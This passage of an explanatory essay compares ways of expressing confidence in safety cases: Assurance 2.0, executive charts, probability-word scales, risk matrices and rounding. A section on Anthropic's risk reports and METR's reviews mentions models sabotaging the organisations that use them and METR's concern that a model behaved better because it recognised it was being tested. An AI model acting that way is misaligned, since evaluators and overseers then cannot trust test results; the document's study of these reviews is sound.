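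Assurance 2.0 has a better label, "unsupported", which applies to any claim affected by an unresolved doubt and to every claim above it. Any probability attached to these claims is meaningless while the doubt remains. The example contains two unresolved doubts. New types of attack have gone undetected for weeks, and there is evidence that people under pressure to keep a system online don't follow the shutdown procedure. Under the method's own rules, nobody should report 0.17 as confidence in the seven-day claim until both doubts are resolved.

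An honest report might read: "The case does not yet show that the developer could stop a new type of attack within seven days. Such attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and executives may resist a shutdown." An executive can see from this what needs fixing, which would not be clear from "low" or "17%". The wording also leaves open whether the developer could in fact stop such an attack in time.

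A large, sound case can score badly even if every doubt is resolved, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on the absolute values. They point out that calculations like these would give rather low confidence in modern aircraft, which have a very good safety record. One reason is that the rules don't account for aircraft's many backup systems, which often mask small faults.

They recommend using the numbers to compare options instead. In the example, resolving the doubt about detection raises confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about shutdown raises it to 0.20. These figures also use invented values, but the comparison is more reliable than the totals. Under the product rule, the first change multiplies the total by 0.85/0.6, or 1.42, and the second by 0.9/0.8, or 1.13, whatever the other five values are. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero in both cases, so the assessor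 has to look at the sums themselves to see which doubt to tackle first.

Barrett and colleagues go on to combine this gain in confidence with the probability that the doubt is justified and the effort of investigating it. Their score adds the first two and divides by the third:

- detection: (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38
- shutdown: (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85

The team should therefore investigate detection first. However, the gain hardly affects the score because it is much smaller than the probability. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding weights and checking how much they change the ranking.

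### What the executive would see

Barrett and colleagues propose a chart for executives with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. High scientific agreement requires thorough reviews by people with different incentives, including third parties such as regulators. The IPCC also rates evidence and agreement, but often merges them into one confidence level. The chart keeps them separate, so an executive could see whether the problem is weak evidence or disagreement among reviewers.

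The example chart shows calculated confidence as low. Barrett and colleagues expect this for a realistic cyber safety case, and they think an executive would be right to ask about it. A case with robust evidence, a sound argument and broad agreement can still score low because it is large. An executive who doesn't know this might reject a good case, while one who does might learn to ignore the fourth rating and then miss a low score caused by a real weakness. It would be safer to leave out the absolute value and show which doubts reduce confidence most.

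The chart also needs a clear claim, so Barrett and colleagues suggest defining "unacceptable risk", for instance by the size and probability of the losses. Otherwise, two executives could agree on the confidence rating but have different claims in mind.

A written "sentencing statement" may accompany the chart. In this statement, which comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessor gives a verdict in the first person and takes responsibility for it. It begins with "I judge", and the assessor then has to explain, among other things:

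- how they understand the system and the importance of the decision
- how the reasoning leads from the evidence to the claim
- which doubts they explored, and what evidence could prove the claim false
- how they dealt with biases and fallacies

Bloomfield and Rushby offer three possible verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient for a judgement. The third verdict separates ignorance from disbelief and is the right one for the seven-day claim. Barrett and colleagues' version is less clear on this point because it opens with a statement that the system satisfies the claim, and the assessor can mention insufficient evidence only further down.

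The statement has an advantage over a rating because a named person has to give reasons that others can challenge. But assessors could also come to fill it in by habit. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey in which some experts feared that safety cases themselves would turn into a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation.

### Advice on visuals and framing

For executives without technical training, Barrett and colleagues prefer visuals to text where possible, with words and numbers to clarify the visuals. They would like to show a curve of possible losses and their probabilities, which contains more information than "a 10% risk", but their analysis can't produce one.

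Barrett and colleagues also recommend negative framing. "There is a 10% chance of harm" and "there is a 90% chance of no harm" describe the same risk, but the second may encourage people to accept it. They cite medical research in which patients were more willing to take a drug when told the chance of having no side effects.

This advice needs care when the number is confidence in a safety case. Negative framing turns "93% confidence that the claim is true" into "7% doubt about the claim", which is even easier to mistake for a 7% chance of catastrophe. Giving both figures and repeating the claim would reduce that danger. It would also avoid using the framing to push the executive towards caution, which goes beyond reporting a judgement.

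Barrett and colleagues did not test the chart, the statement or the framing on decision-makers. They recommend that developers test their visuals, for example in randomised trials, and keep the designers out of the feedback rounds. Such tests are necessary because people can misread pictures too, as some of the Dutch analysts and cadets did with darker lines. A rating chart is a different kind of picture, so people might misread it less often, but it might also lead executives to average four ratings they should consider separately.

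### Risk words in Anthropic's reports

Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how AI developers should assess confidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several risk reports that sum up each danger in a few words. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

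Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 extended this approach to four dangers.

| Danger | Overall assessment |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| People use a model to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| People use a model to make new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

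The summary table gives no numerical ranges for these words and no period over which the risks apply. Just below the table, Anthropic describes the risks as "low" for all four dangers, dropping the distinction between "low" and "very low". The report discusses both the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer behaved like Anthropic. These could be very different, but the table gives only one assessment for each danger.

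Anthropic does attach a number to another phrase in the same report. It prioritises forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which it defines in a footnote as, for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more. For the likelihood of sabotage, it describes situations instead of giving numbers. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely checked what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. These descriptions help readers see what would change the judgement, but they don't show whether "very low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, which is an enormous difference when the risk is a catastrophe.

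Bloomfield and Rushby define "negligible" more usefully, though also without a number. They sort the doubts that remain at the end of an assessment into three groups:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above an agreed threshold by itself.
- A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many such doubts together might exceed it.
- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when added together.

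On this scale, a risk that is "very low but not negligible" would probably be minor, and the assessor would have to count the other such risks. Experts still have to set the threshold, but once they do, readers know what the assessor commits to by calling a risk "negligible".

Anthropic's later assessments show that one phrase can cover different levels of risk. In a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than those in the February report, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is helpful because "very low" alone would have hidden the increase. Anthropic kept its assessment of alignment risk at "very low" for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

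In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said the change reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

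Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate, as it was for the SIL 2 safety function. But readers can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic now thinks harm is more probable or trusts its earlier estimate less. An intelligence analyst would report those judgements separately. Anthropic came closer to this in February, when it added "with substantial uncertainty" to its assessment of new weapons.

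The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 use a finer set of words, including "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The headings give no probabilities. One heading calls severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely". Four lower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training and an alignment assessment. Two of them use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely", which raises the question of how such words combine.

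The stronger word at the top could be justified if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose each one alone would lower an assessor's probability of hidden misalignment from 50% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 3/7. If they were independent, all four together would lower it to about 3%. If they all depended on the same assumption, such as that models behave normally during tests, the probability might stay close to 30%. A reader can't tell from the words which case is nearer the truth, and so has to examine how far the evidence overlaps.

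### How outside reviewers responded

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models pose no "significant risk" of contributing significantly to a catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

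In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR (2026) considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the tests for misalignment. METR thought a model might have behaved better because it recognised it was being tested, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

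The agreement on the final wording was weaker support for Anthropic's argument than it might seem, because part of METR's confidence came from events after the model's release. It also did not show that the two organisations had the same probability in mind. Sherman Kent's colleagues had likewise agreed on a phrase while thinking of very different odds.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as "very low", but METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support this rating. It found significant problems with the overall argument and with how Anthropic had interpreted its results. This criticism doesn't imply that the risk was high. A chart like Barrett and colleagues' could show the difference with a separate, low rating for the quality of the argument.

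A later disclosure affected another of the February ratings. Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, among its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapon. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the August report revealed that these classifiers hadn't run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and that the setting that turned off blocking had also turned off logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

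Anthropic searched the transcripts and found 1,197 that it considered high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or deliberate testing, so the actual harm may have been small, and "very low" may still have been a fair description. But its readers in February couldn't have known about the gap, even if Anthropic had reported a numerical band. Only a check of whether the classifiers were running everywhere could have revealed it.

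Reviewers need enough access and independence to make such checks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, basing it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and calling their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it requested no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anyone rating "scientific agreement" for an executive should consider terms like these, since a veto could keep an unfavourable review from being published.

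METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An executive who saw only that both organisations called the risk "low" would miss that disagreement.

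## The same judgement on every scale and where the scales differ

Anthropic's risk words have no published bands, but most of the older scales do, so a reader can look up the same number on each of those and compare the labels. Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.93 that a system is acceptably safe.

### Looking up 0.93

| Scale | Where 0.93 falls | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | The centre of 87–99% | Almost certain |
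| US directive | 80–95% | Very likely, or highly probable |
| UK yardstick | Between about 90% and about 95% | None |
| NATO | Above 90% | Highly likely |
| IPCC | 90–100% | Very likely |
| EFSA | 90–95% | Very likely |
| Certus (2025) | Above "high", which ends at 0.90 | Not "high"; the next word up is "very high" |
| Visual Assessment of Arguments, evenly spaced | Top band of both scales | For sure acceptable |
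| Phrases for training language models | 0.90–1 | Certain |

The American label allows up to 20% doubt, while "certain" and "for sure" suggest almost none. Even the same phrase can cover different ranges. "Almost certain" starts at 87% for Kent, 95% for American and British analysts, and 99% for EFSA. Kent used it for the judgement that an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph was military, which the evidence made about 90% likely. An analyst following ODNI's directive would call that "very likely".

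On the UK government's scale, 93% falls between "highly likely", which ends at about 90%, and "almost certain", which starts at about 95%. "Almost certain" is slightly closer, but it overstates the analyst's confidence. The government marks these limits as approximate, so the analyst could use either term, but the reader would not know whether the analyst had rounded up or down.

On the IPCC scale, 0.93 is both "likely" and "very likely" because the bands overlap, but "very likely" is more informative. Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the boundaries as fuzzy, so report authors need not justify choosing 90% over 89%. However, an assessor who reached 0.93 from one thin study should not write "very likely", because the IPCC normally requires high confidence in a finding before authors state its likelihood.

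In the Visual Assessment of Arguments, the label depends on what makes up the other 0.07. With belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.93, 0.07, 0), the evidence is complete and some of it counts against the claim. With (0.93, 0, 0.07), nothing counts against the claim but some evidence is missing. By the recipe for counting evidence, 27 favourable results and no unfavourable ones give roughly the second opinion. Cyra and Górski's formulas give:

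| Opinion | Conf | Dec | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0.07, 0) | 1 | 0.93 | For sure acceptable |
| (0.93, 0, 0.07) | 0.93 | 1 | For sure acceptable |

The words are the same in both cases, although a manager should investigate the adverse evidence in the first and might order more tests in the second. This happens whenever belief is at least 0.9 and the rest is all disbelief or all uncertainty. At lower levels of belief the words differ. With belief of 0.75, they are "for sure tolerable" in the first case and "with very high confidence acceptable" in the second. The method therefore does not distinguish the two cases at the high levels of belief that a safety case is supposed to reach.

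The rating also depends on whether 0.93 is the belief or the final probability. With a base rate of 0.5 and no disbelief, a probability of 0.93 corresponds to a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, which is rated only "with very high confidence acceptable".

### Why two of the scales cannot take the number

A safety integrity level describes how often a safety function fails, so it cannot express confidence in a claim. Someone who mistakes the assessor's 0.07 doubt for a failure probability will translate it to SIL 1, but that level gives no information about the system.

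The assessor can attach a numerical confidence to a level, as in "0.93 confidence in SIL 2 or better". If the most likely failure probability is 0.003 and the assessor's beliefs follow a lognormal curve, the mean is about 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. With no assumption about the curve, the mean could be as high as 0.07 + 0.01 − 0.0007 = 0.0793, or about one failure in 13 demands, which is in the SIL 1 band.

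Forensic scales describe how much a finding should change someone's belief, so placing a confidence of 0.93 on one also requires a starting point. Confidence of 0.93 is odds of about 13.3 to 1. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to reach those odds from different starting points, with its label on the European forensic scale.

| Confidence before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.93 | Label for the evidence |
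|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,315 | Strong |
| 10% | 120 | Moderately strong |
| 50% | 13 | Moderate |
| 80% | 3.3 | Weak |

An assessor who started at 95% would have seen evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 0.7, and would still report 0.93.

### The scales side by side

| Scale | Quantity labelled | Levels | Gaps or overlaps | Separate rating of the basis | Published key | Tests on readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
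| Safety integrity levels | Probability or rate of failure | 4 | Neither | No | Yes | None reported |
| Visual Assessment of Arguments | Direction and completeness of the evidence | 21 combinations | Neither, but ties at the cut-points | Yes, the confidence word | Spacing rule only | Assessors only |
| Certus | Confidence in a claim | 7, later 9 | Gradual edges | No | Partly | None yet |
| Kent's table | Probability of a claim | 5 | Gaps at 12–20% and 60–63% | No | Yes | Survey of similar phrases |
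| US directive | Probability of a claim | 7 | Shared end-points | Yes | Yes, for probability | Yes, on the public |
| UK yardstick | Probability of a claim | 7 | Gaps of about 5 points | Yes, with a statement | Yes, for probability | Yes, on Dutch analysts and cadets |
| IPCC | Probability of a finding | 7, plus 3 extra | Overlaps | Yes | Yes, for likelihood | Yes, in 24 countries |
| European forensic scale | Likelihood ratio | 7 | Gap between 1 and 2 | No | Yes | Yes, of similar phrases |
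| Anthropic's risk reports | Risk of a catastrophe | Not fixed | Unclear without bands | Occasionally | No | None reported |

Researchers have tested probability words on readers far more than they have tested the engineering scales.

An organisation can publish a key without anybody having measured how people use the words before the bands were chosen. Fleiner and Vennekens report complaints that small groups chose the established bands by opinion and that the scales lack empirical validation. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations' vocabularies vary greatly and that researchers had tested only a few.

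### Combining levels

Suppose a plan works only if two independent claims are both true, and each is "likely", with a probability of 0.7. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale. A reader who sees "likely" twice may well assume that the plan is likely to work.

A reader told only that two claims are each "likely" can't calculate the chance that both are true. The American "likely" runs from 55% to 80%, so if the claims are independent, that chance could be anywhere from 30% ("unlikely") to 64% ("likely"). If the claims might be related, it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, even if the reader knows that each claim has a probability of exactly 70%.

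Combining two opinions about one claim requires a different calculation from finding the probability that two claims are both true. Fleiner and Vennekens cite research in which people who heard "likely" from two advisers concluded that the event was "very likely", and they treat this as a mistake. It is one if both advisers relied on the same evidence. But if their evidence is independent and the event had a 50% probability before either adviser's evidence was considered, two judgements of 0.7 combine to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, which is "very likely" on the American scale. Two judgements of 0.7 can therefore lead to 0.49 for two independent claims both being true, 0.7 for one claim judged twice from the same evidence, or 0.84 for one claim judged from independent evidence.

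Mastrandrea and colleagues avoid one form of the problem by telling authors to report the certainty of causes and effects separately. A report might say that a drought is likely and that crops would likely fail if one occurred. The reader can then see that the chance of a drought followed by crop failure is lower than either of those two chances.

Many organisations instead give each level a number and do arithmetic with the numbers. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects, as the Toulouse group did, that levels only put things in order. Adding or multiplying such numbers can give an answer that depends on the scoring system. Krisper lists several systems in use for five levels from "very low" to "very high", including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. They can rank the same ratings in opposite orders:

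| Pair of ratings | Average with 1 to 5 | Average with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high and very low | 3 | 8.5 |
| High and medium | 3.5 | 6 |

The objection is weaker when each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Adding levels is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, just as adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. The sum still depends on the factors being equal, and it can't recover differences within a level.

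### How a smaller risk gets a higher rating

Cox showed that combining two levels in a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the simplest case, a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity. A hazard is "high" if both are high, "medium" if one is high, and "low" if neither is. The actual risk is frequency multiplied by severity. With both on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut-points at 0.5, two hazards might compare like this:

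| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Actual risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (high) | 0.05 (low) | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B has four times the risk of hazard A but a lower rating. Hazard A's frequency puts it in a higher cell, even though its severity is close to zero. Hazard B's frequency and severity are both moderate and fall just below the cut-point.

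In both rows, frequency and severity add up to 0.75. If all hazards followed that pattern, the "medium" ones would have risks below 0.125 and the "low" ones would have risks between 0.125 and 0.141. The matrix would therefore get every comparison between the two groups wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half right. Such a pattern is plausible because severe accidents are often rarer than minor ones.

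Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. On the standard's matrix, the first leak is "medium" because each spill is negligible, and the second is "high".

Better colours can't fully solve the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of frequency against severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve, because a higher frequency makes up for a lower severity. The matrix's cells are rectangles, so these curves cut across them. Cox requires, at minimum, that every hazard in the top category be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one. A top cell therefore can't share an edge with a bottom cell, so the matrix needs at least three ratings.

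With two further requirements, Cox found only one possible colouring for a three-by-three matrix with three ratings. Every cell in the lowest row or column is "low", the cell with the highest frequency and severity is "high", and the rest are "medium". Even this matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. If the cut-points are at one-third and two-thirds, a hazard with a frequency of 0.32 and a severity of 1 is rated "low", although its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.32. A hazard with 0.34 for both is rated "medium", although its risk is only about 0.12.

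It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to build a matrix for twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Severe infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but no infection rated "low" had a higher risk than one rated "medium". Misrankings appeared only after the team added invented infections that followed the same trend. The bigger problem was that risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, which is reasonable for a first look at a long list of hazards.

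A single confidence scale avoids this error. But an organisation that combines a probability word and a confidence rating into one traffic light is using a matrix, and it should check which pairs the colours rank in the wrong order.

### Rounding once or at every step

An assessor can carry confidence upwards through an argument as numbers, as Barrett and colleagues do, and choose a word only for the top claim. Alternatively, the assessor can choose a word at every step and use it in the next calculation.

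The table compares the two approaches for an argument whose premises are all independent and necessary, each with a confidence of 0.93. Each assessor combines the premises in pairs, then combines the results in pairs. The assessor who rounds at every step replaces each result with the midpoint of its American band before continuing.

| Number of premises | Exact confidence | Word after rounding once | Word after rounding at every step |
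|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | Very likely | Very likely |
| 2 | 0.86 | Very likely | Likely |
| 4 | 0.75 | Likely | Roughly even chance |
| 8 | 0.56 | Likely | Unlikely |

Rounding at every step turns a claim that is more likely than not into an "unlikely" one. It can also overstate confidence. Premises at 0.81 start in the same band, so they get the same words in the last column. Four of them have a combined confidence of 0.43, which should be "unlikely" but comes out as a "roughly even chance".

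In Certus, the FUSE rule rounds down at each step, so any rounding error is towards caution when all the items are supporting evidence. The result can still depend on how the developer groups the evidence. Suppose four pieces of evidence have scores of 5 ("very high"), 4 ("high"), 4 and 3 ("medium"). Their average is 4. If the developer first groups 5 with 4 and 4 with 3, the two averages round down to 4 and 3, and the average of those rounds down to 3. Grouping 5 with 3 and 4 with 4 gives 4 again.

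Many reviewers would find a rule written in words, like those in Diemert and Weber's Certus, easier to check than a formula, and this is the best argument for using words at every step. The assessor may also have no meaningful numbers to work with. Idmessaoud and colleagues' qualitative method never assigns numbers, so it avoids rounding errors, but it also can't use arithmetic.

Where confidence is recorded as numbers, software can use them to calculate confidence in higher-level claims and display a word beside each claim for reviewers to read. The words aren't used in the calculations, so the rounding affects only the display. Further rounding can still happen after the report leaves the assessor, for instance when a manager changes "very likely" to "high confidence" and a regulator then looks up "high" on another scale.

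### Choices for the designer of a scale

A designer first has to decide where to put the cut-points. Evenly spaced ones are easy to remember and can be reconstructed without a table. For critical systems, the case is stronger for cut-points at confidence of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, where each step cuts the doubt tenfold, so that 0.93 and 0.9999 don't share a word. If readers are unlikely to see the key, the cut-points should follow how they ordinarily use the words, which Ho and colleagues developed methods for finding. If the scale serves one recurring decision, such as whether to evacuate an embassy, a cut-point belongs at the number where the best action changes.

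When a scale's probability bands meet, every judgement has a word, including a judgement of 0.93. Gaps between bands encourage analysts to commit to one side, and overlapping bands suit authors who can defend a minimum probability but not a maximum.

The number of levels should depend partly on how finely people can judge. When Cyra and Górski's students repeated a judgement, their answers typically moved by about one word on the confidence scale, so a finer scale would mostly have recorded noise. Fleiner and Vennekens say people can tell apart at most about seven ranks, although some forecasters can manage more. The best reason to add levels is to preserve real differences, especially when skilled assessors get regular feedback.

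Krisper points out that an odd number of levels gives assessors a neutral middle, which suits evenly balanced evidence. An even number makes them lean one way, which helps if they would otherwise choose the middle to avoid a decision. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so designers may want to add a level more extreme than they expect anyone to need, to make the level next to it easier to choose.

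A single scale is easier to act on, and readers can't confuse probability with the quality of the evidence if they see only one. The reason to use two scales is that adverse evidence and missing evidence require different responses. Readers may still miss the difference when given two words, as the two "for sure acceptable" opinions show. For a claim with high confidence, a sentence about the remaining 0.07 would be more useful than a second rating.

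Numbers and words can also share one scale. According to Diemert and Weber, users of the newer Certus can work with either its nine named levels or degrees of membership in them. This suits a team whose members disagree about numbers, but everyone needs to know how the levels and degrees of membership correspond.

The last choice is whether reaching a level should trigger a decision automatically. With a fixed rule, developers know in advance what they have to achieve, and an executive can't as easily relax the requirement when a launch is late. But a fixed rule also gives people a reason to argue that a borderline case falls on the side they prefer. Krisper says that moving a borderline car component from level D to level C can halve the development effort. The rating depends partly on how often drivers meet a hazardous situation, and the examples in the automotive standard distinguish "a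 few times a year" from "once a month or more" without making clear where six times a year belongs. Developers can also choose between counting how often the situation occurs and measuring how long it lasts, which may change the level.

Krisper would replace such levels with fully quantitative methods. These avoid range compression and invalid arithmetic, but a rule based on a number still needs a threshold, which people can dispute. A level can instead trigger a closer review of the number and the reasons behind it. That takes more time and gives the reviewer more discretion, so it suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than routine ones. Any rule that uses a word must also specify the scale. If a regulator requires a system to be "almost certainly" safe, confidence of 0.93 meets that requirement on Kent's table but not on the American one.
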